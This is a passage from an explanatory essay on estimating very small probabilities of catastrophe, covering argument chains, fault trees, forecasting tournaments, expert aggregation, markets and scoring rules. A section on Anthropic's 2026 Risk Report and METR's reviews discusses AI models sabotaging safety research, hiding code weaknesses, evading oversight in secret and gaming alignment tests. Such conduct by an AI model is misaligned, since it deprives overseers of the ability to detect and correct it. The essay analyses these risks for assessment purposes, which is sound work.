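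A simplified version of Sandberg and colleagues' argument multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star produces a civilisation. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about a hundred civilisations and will almost certainly not be empty. If each factor is instead unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still a hundred, but there is roughly a one in five chance that the galaxy has none. The galaxy is empty when a few factors are close to zero, and very crowded galaxies in other cases keep the average up. With realistic ranges, Sandberg and colleagues found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, so its apparent emptiness should not surprise us much.

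Ranges don't always lower a probability. If a forecaster's uncertainties about Carlsmith's steps are independent of each other, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the answer stays at 5.1%. Ranges affect the total in two other situations.

The estimates for different steps can be too high or too low together. For example, if AI turns out to be hard to control, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps all become more likely. In the extreme case, all six steps have either the higher values used earlier, which multiply to 13%, or the lower ones, which multiply to 1.7%. If the two sets of values are equally likely, the forecast is 7.2%. This is higher than the product of Carlsmith's own estimates, even though the average for each step is the same as his.

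The other case is when an event has many chances to happen, as life has many chances to arise. Suppose companies release a hundred AI systems and each has a 1% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 63%. But suppose the 1% is an average over two possibilities. Either the usual training method is flawed, which has a 10% chance of being true and would give each system a 10% chance of escaping, or the method is sound and none escapes. The chance of at least one escape is then about 10%, but if any systems escape, about ten probably will.

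A forecaster gives a computer a range of probabilities for each step and a rule for how those probabilities are correlated. The computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the spread of the overall probability as well as its average, which helps anyone deciding whether more research is worth paying for.

### Trees and networks

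A single chain of steps can't represent a danger that could arise in several ways. Engineers who study reactors and aircraft use fault trees, which begin with the accident and work backwards through its possible causes. The analyst multiplies conditional probabilities when several failures must all happen. If any one failure is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that none happens and subtracts it from 100%. A Bayesian network adds links between branches that share a cause.

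Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. Its longest section is about whether the company's AI models could use their access inside an organisation in ways that lead to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding weaknesses in code. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such a catastrophe. It considers known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects behaviour almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The argument depends on how likely each kind is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would stop it. Separate branches cover other pathways and misalignment that somebody creates on purpose.

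Adding a branch for other pathways is a sensible response to the complaint about missing routes, but it is hard to support. Anthropic mainly argues that it has thought carefully about what could go wrong and that the eight pathways cover what it could think of.

Much of the tree also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight in secret. Much of Anthropic's other evidence is that nobody has observed serious misalignment, which means little if a model could hide it. Suppose, as an invented example of a shared cause, that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can hide its behaviour. Each safeguard fails 90% of the time if it can and about 6% of the time if it can't, and the failures are otherwise independent. Each safeguard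 still fails about 10% of the time overall, but the chance that all three fail together is now 3.7%.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

However carefully a forecaster builds a tree, the result is right only if the tree is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what to do about this. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. A catastrophe either happens when the argument is sound or happens when it isn't, so the two chances add up to the total:

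P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. To get the overall probability, the reader also has to estimate how likely the reasoning is to be correct and how likely catastrophe is if it isn't.

Suppose an assessment puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so the reader sees only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens adds almost nothing. The reader's probability should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe did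 happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though mostly from rounding and copying.

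"Probing the Improbable" recommends looking for mistakes separately in the theory, the model and the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. This was a gap in the theory, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed it.

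The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to estimate. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a flaw is no reason to expect disaster. A reasonable choice is the probability the reader would have given without the argument, perhaps from a reference class. The formula then averages the argument's estimate and this prior, weighted by the reader's confidence in the argument.

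The correction matters mainly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. This table uses a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Corrected chance |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 90.4% |

Extra uncertainty can move a middling estimate of risk up or down, but it will mostly raise an estimate of one in a billion, which can hardly go lower. For the same reason, doubt about an argument for near-certain doom can only lower the estimate. A reader persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone still has reason to ask how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. If their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, it can't justify an estimate of 99.9% unless the reader already thought extinction almost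 certain before reading it.

Ord and colleagues also considered that their own argument might be mistaken. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would become about one in ten million. They didn't think their argument would rule out trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

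### The case of the particle colliders

Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touch into strange matter. An influential 1999 paper used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

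The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this ignored observer selection, since nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held. The episode is evidence that even good physicists can miss a serious gap in an argument, and that such a mistake doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

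Ord and colleagues started with the risk that people might accept from the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety report had only a one in ten thousand chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume that without a substantive argument, though they didn't claim that disaster was likely. CERN went ahead, and none of the feared disasters has happened.

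They did admire how the later work on black holes combined three arguments. The first was that any black hole would evaporate. If that was wrong, any black hole that cosmic rays could produce safely would also be harmless in a collider. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or old dense stars would already have vanished, which they have not. All three arguments would have to fail before anyone was in danger. If each had a 1% chance of failing and they were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. They share some physics, so the real figure is higher, but adding a second argument with different premises still helps more than making the first more precise.

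### A claim of low risk from an AI company

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

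Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

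The reviewers accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the argument, and the formula shows why that matters. Anthropic's claims use words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely" rather than numbers, so these figures are invented. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't, and there is a 30% chance that it isn't. The total risk is then 0.31%. If Anthropic improved its calculation and made the first figure a hundred times smaller, the total would still be 0.30%. If it instead improved its evidence and cut the chance of a flaw to 5%, the total would fall to 0.06%.

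A second argument, partly separate from the first, is that the models' capabilities are limited. Even if a model is misaligned and the safeguards are poor, it may fail at what it attempts. In the example, this could bring the 1% down to 0.1% and the total to about 0.04%. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, although it considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Neither limited capabilities nor a record of use will support a low estimate for long, because capabilities are rising quickly and a few quiet weeks with one model are little guide to a stronger one.

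Outside review reduces the chance of a hidden flaw only in the material the reviewers can examine. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in the reasoning but had little way to tell whether the underlying data were wrong. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions. It also included a review of the assessment by Claude, which is a weak check when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

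METR had much more access when it examined Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. An earlier METR review had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

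Such assessments have had flaws in practice. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic also revised its past rating for one category of chemical and biological risk to a worse one, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The company took eleven months to notice the gap.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) thinks the difficulty goes beyond one company. She calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for a period of months. If she is right, a developer that claims a one in a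 million chance of catastrophe would need independent evidence that its tests work before anyone else could use the figure.

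## Getting small probabilities from experts, forecasters and markets

The methods in the last two sections rely on people's estimates, such as the chance of each step in an argument. People are bad at estimating probabilities well below 1%. They usually ignore a very unlikely event, as if its chance were zero, but if a researcher asks them to think about it, they picture it happening and give far too high a figure. Morris, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, because measuring the belief changes it.

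Ordinary mistakes also push small estimates upwards. Someone whose considered estimate is 0.1% can err downwards by only 0.1 percentage points, but upwards by almost 100. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and notes that averaging doesn't remove it. If nine people answer 0.1% and one person carelessly answers 10%, the average is 1.09%, about eleven times the other nine people's estimate.

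Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalled, she said she had to be an optimist, and then gave a probability of about 15%.

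Such errors matter for policy. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.000001% risk, governments should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger. They would then guard against some dangers as though they were a thousand times more likely than forecasters think.

### Ways of asking

One remedy is to ask for "1 in X" instead of a percentage. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as election forecasts, are between about 5% and 95%, so a respondent who means "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2%. The "1 in X" format makes it easy to answer 1 in a million. But it may introduce its own bias, because people associate such odds with lotteries, and 1 in 1,000 can sound like a bigger risk than 0.1%.

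Another is a logarithmic scale, on which each step makes an event ten times less likely. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) proposed scoring an event by −log₁₀(*p*), where *p* is its probability. A certain event scores 0, having a birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, and being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4. The scores of independent events add, so having a birthday tomorrow and being struck by lightning within a year together score 8.0, about the same as winning the Powerball jackpot. On this scale, 3% scores 1.5 and 0.38% scores 2.4.

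Forecasters can also compare the event with risks whose size they know. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she revised her answer to one in 70,000, closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000. One success is weak evidence, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method would help on average.

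A related approach is to rank several risks from most to least likely before assigning probabilities. People may know that a pandemic is more likely than an asteroid strike without knowing the probability of either. They can then check their numbers against the ranking and catch contradictions, such as a higher probability for the asteroid. This doesn't correct estimates that are all too high or too low, since someone could rank ten risks perfectly and still give each a probability a thousand times too high.

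Finally, forecasters can practise giving small probabilities. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends exercises in simulated worlds, where people would assign many probabilities below 1% and see how often the events happened.

There is little evidence about which of these remedies makes forecasts more accurate. Ritchie proposed his scale without testing it, and the case for ranking first rests mostly on common sense. Researchers can test a format on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people suggested some formats were more accurate than others, but he didn't know whether this would hold up. A format that works for lightning might still fail for extinction, which has no past frequency to check forecasts against. Karger proposed intermediate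 questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a given person fifty years from now, for which the past is only a partial guide.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made their forecasts privately. In later stages they worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning, argued and revised their forecasts.

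Paying for accuracy on distant questions was difficult because few people care about a bonus due in 2100. For short-range questions, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. For longer-range questions, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more if those predictions were close to the groups' actual answers. They could also win prizes for explanations that their teammates found useful.

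Reciprocal scoring assumes that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the right answer. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and his collaborators paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave a third no incentive. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. The questions in that experiment could be settled soon. On extinction questions, a participant who thinks everyone else has missed something important earns more by predicting the others' answer than by giving the one they believe is right. The published XPT results mostly use people's own forecasts, which were not rewarded through reciprocal scoring.

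The table gives the medians for AI from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
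| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high. The two groups were closer on the total risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates for catastrophe of 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, and for extinction of 6% and 1%.

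The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Despite these low probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

The superforecasters' estimate is low partly because they doubt that AGI will arrive. Among those who answered a later survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI exists by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The later question, unlike the earlier one, did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, so the change in wording may explain part of both increases.

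### Four months of argument

The tournament was meant to bring the two sides closer, and it mostly failed. In the private first round, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure had fallen only from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight. Karger put little weight on even this change, because participants influenced one another and AI was in the news.

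Some of the arguments were poor. Karger described experts who based their forecasts on a book by Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. But other participants changed their minds when someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when they would never be embarrassed by the result. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

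The format could also explain why participants barely changed their forecasts. Some who commented on the announcement complained that the written threads were slow and wished they could have held calls. Half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study of sceptics and concerned participants, people worked more intensively and still barely changed their forecasts, so better discussion alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

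It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters had good records, but those records came from questions that were settled within about two years. The experts knew more about the subject, but they were self-selected for being willing to spend months on questions about human extinction, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The superforecasters were self-selected too, and three told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real.

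Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, although only five experts were in that group. This supports the low estimates only if people who predict others' answers well also predict the distant future well. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025.

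### The public survey

The institute also surveyed several hundred college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then surveyed the same people again with a form that asked for odds and listed eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

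The form asked for odds instead of percentages and also added examples, which may have had more influence than the odds, though people often cite the result as the effect of asking for odds. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They probably meant "as unlikely as anything on your list", in which case neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million was a considered estimate.

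It is unknown whether experts would respond in the same way. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that the public's answers had moved by almost six orders of magnitude. If the experts' answers moved by only three, their 3% would become 0.003%. Experts can also have their own anchors. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%.

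Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. A fair test would randomly assign each expert to one of four forms, which would ask for either percentages or odds, with or without examples. Until someone runs it, the XPT medians are better evidence of how the groups compare than of the absolute level of risk. Both groups answered the same questions in the same format, so a bias from the format would affect the comparison less than the absolute estimates, though it could still affect one group more than the other.

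### Estimates in 2026

The newest large set of expert estimates comes from the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall estimates, along with four leading AI models' answers to a similar question on September 10. All of these figures are for an AI catastrophe that kills at least about a tenth of humanity.

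| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts' 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has advanced a great deal since then. The two panels contain different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. For 2030, the XPT's 0.35% covered about eight years and LEAP's 0.3% covers about four and a half, so LEAP's experts gave a higher risk per year in the near term.

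The AI models' figures are close to those of the XPT experts. Models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody has checked their accuracy on events like this. Their figures may partly reproduce human estimates in their training data. Their forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Some estimates are much higher because they use a lower threshold. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of them. But a "catastrophe" in that study could mean a million deaths, or it could mean $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy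 or privacy without any deaths.

Differences in definition can't explain everything. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Christiano's "meaningful" could mean many different probabilities, and a loss of control would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity. If he meant 1%, his view would be consistent with LEAP's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 if at most about 30% of such losses of control killed that many people by then. If he meant 10%, that share could be at most about 3%, and he and the median LEAP expert would be more likely to disagree about the danger. The panel also answered about three months before he spoke.

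Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone over roughly the next decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as an example of the fashion for reducing a complicated question to one made-up figure. But the figure does make it possible to see how much he disagrees with the XPT's AI experts. It is at least nine times the 1.1% they gave for extinction by 2050, and it covers a much shorter period.

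### Combining answers that differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose five experts give the chance of some catastrophe as 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. There are three common ways to combine their answers:

- The mean is their sum divided by five, which is 4.2%.
- The median is the middle answer, 0.1%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, convert each answer to odds, multiply the five together, take the fifth root and convert back. The result is about 0.08%.

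The mean is more than fifty times the geometric mean, so the choice of method can matter more than anything the experts know.

The mean is correct if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be that one. But it depends heavily on the highest answer, which contributes 4 of the 4.2 percentage points. If that answer fell from 20% to 10%, the mean would fall to 2.2%, while lowering the lowest answer to zero would have no visible effect.

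The median protects against jokes, typing errors and fanatics, so the XPT had good reason to use it. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. If the expert with the highest estimate discovered something alarming and moved from 20% to 90%, the median would still be 0.1%.

An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if all five experts see evidence that triples the odds, their combined odds triple too. The ordinary mean lacks this property. The mean of the five updated answers is 9.2%, but applying the same evidence directly to the original mean of 4.2% gives 11.7%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny answers, which people are worst at giving. If the lowest expert gave an answer a thousand times smaller, the result would fall from 0.08% to 0.02%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

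Adding experts doesn't necessarily help. If a sixth expert says 60%, the mean rises from 4.2% to 13.5%, the median rises to 0.55% and the geometric mean rises to 0.27%. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that the errors in expert forecasts from several fields were fat-tailed, meaning that extreme errors were common enough to outweigh all the rest. In simulations, averages of such numbers might never settle on a stable value, and using more experts made the results worse. Cooke recommends combining full probability distributions and giving more weight to experts who have done well on test questions.

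His finding applies only partly to the five experts. Because probabilities can't exceed 100%, the average of their estimates would stabilise as more experts were added, though a small panel may have far too few. A probability for a yes-or-no event is also already a complete forecast of that event. Organisers could follow his advice by asking each expert for a distribution over a quantity, such as the number of people AI will kill by 2100, then averaging the distributions and calculating the chance that the number exceeds a tenth of humanity.

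Publishing all five answers is better than publishing any one summary. An office that needs a single number to calculate expected value has good reason to use the mean if it trusts the experts equally, but it should first examine the reasoning behind the 20% answer, which accounts for nearly all of the mean. Karger advises repeating a calculation with each group's forecast. If the conclusion is the same at 0.3% and 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision.

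### What markets can reveal

Market prices combine the opinions of people who lose money when they are wrong, which ought to discourage careless answers. But prices are least reliable for unlikely events. The economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers found in a 2010 study of American horse racing that bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while bets on favourites lost under 6%. At 100 to 1, a loss of 61% means the horse wins about 0.4% of the time, although its odds imply nearly 1%.

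Prediction markets can also overprice long shots, because traders who bet against them give up the interest they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if an event happens within a year, and savings accounts pay 4%. At any price below about 4 cents, a trader who is certain the event won't happen would earn more by leaving the money in the bank than by betting against it. The price could therefore stay at 3 cents even if everyone thought the event impossible. Exchanges that pay interest on traders' deposits reduce this distortion.

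Extinction is even harder to bet on, because nobody could collect the winnings. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

This bet is in effect a loan, so the probability it implies depends on the interest rate. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 by 2030, and the bet favours him only if he puts the chance of doom above 35%. At 5% above inflation, the threshold is about 6%. A 0.1% risk would change the repayment too little to notice beside the chance that the borrower defaults.

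Insurance works better for disasters after which there is still somebody to pay. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Pricing a specified attack mainly shows what it would cost if it happened, so an insurer still has to get the probability elsewhere.

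In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect transformative AI. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and those who expect to be very rich soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In both cases, lenders would demand higher rates. Long-term real rates were low, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within thirty years.

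The size of the effect can be estimated with a simplified example, a bond that pays a dollar in thirty years, with some chance that by then the dollar will be worthless to its owner because everyone is either dead or extremely rich. A 50% chance halves the bond's price, which raises its annual yield by about 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance raises it by 0.35 points, and a 3% chance by 0.1 points. Ordinary news can move long-term yields by a tenth of a point in a day. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against a high probability of transformative AI, but they can't be used to distinguish a 3% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk.

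Even the stronger inference is open to objections. Investors may not have thought seriously about AI, and those who have can't easily correct the price, since they might wait decades for a profit and couldn't enjoy one if humanity went extinct. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. Government borrowing, central banks and the cost of building data centres also move rates, so a rise wouldn't prove that investors expect a transformation.

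Later work has tested parts of the argument. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which supports one step of the argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The result is hard to reconcile with investors becoming more convinced of transformative AI with each release. But there were few releases, and many other things affect yields over several weeks.

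## Checking forecasts of rare events

The probabilities that experts, superforecasters and markets give for extreme outcomes differ by factors of ten or more. People usually decide whom to trust by checking whose forecasts come true. This works poorly for rare events, because a forecaster who gives 1% and one who gives 0.01% both think the event almost certainly won't happen.

### Grading a probability

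A scoring rule grades a forecast probability against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen and 0.98 if it does. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 4.6 if it does. Lower scores are better under both rules, and both are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

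If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster gives *p*, the expected penalty for the error is:

- Brier: (*p* − *q*)²
- Logarithmic: *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

| Forecast when the true chance is 1% | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

If the true probability is 1%, the Brier rule penalises a forecast of 3% about four times as heavily as a forecast of 0.01%, because 3% is further from the truth in percentage points. The logarithmic rule reverses this, penalising 0.01% about four times as heavily because it is too low by a factor of a hundred.

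The logarithmic rule is better suited to catastrophes. Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the stakes, so a probability a hundred times too small makes the expected loss a hundred times too small. Logarithmic scores also measure evidence. If one of a hundred events happens, a forecaster who said 0.01% each time scores 3.6 worse than one who said 1%. Under Bayes' rule, the results therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of about 37, the exponential of 3.6.

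The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so someone who types 0% by mistake for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Organisers can cap the penalty, but then forecasters have no reason to distinguish between probabilities low enough to reach the cap.

The Brier score can't exceed 1, so one bad forecast does limited damage. It also has two useful components, calibration and resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists in its instructions to language models. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose somebody gives 1% to each of 300 events, of which 294 are impossible and six have an even chance. About three of the 300, or 1%, will happen, so the forecaster will look well calibrated despite being badly wrong about the six that could happen.

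### How many cases it takes

If an event has a 1% chance in each of 300 independent cases, the chance that it never happens is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. So 300 cases without the event are just enough to support a claim of "below 1%" by the usual 95% standard. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because *n* cases without the event support a claim that the probability is below about 3/*n*. Supporting "below 0.1%" takes 3,000 cases, and "below one in a million" takes three million. If the event happens once, the number required for "below 1%" rises to about 475.

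A river town would need 300 years without a flood to support a claim that its yearly flood risk is below 1%. It could instead study 300 similar towns for one year, but towns on the same river flood together, so they don't count as separate cases. Likewise, 300 forecasts about AI don't count as separate cases if they all depend on how fast models improve.

A single case provides almost no evidence of whether a small probability was accurate. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) gave a 0.1% chance that this would happen before July 2025. (The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had already solved one.) It didn't happen, but that outcome was only 1.11 times as likely under a probability of 0.1% as under one of 10% (0.999 / 0.9).

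### Whether the extremes are right

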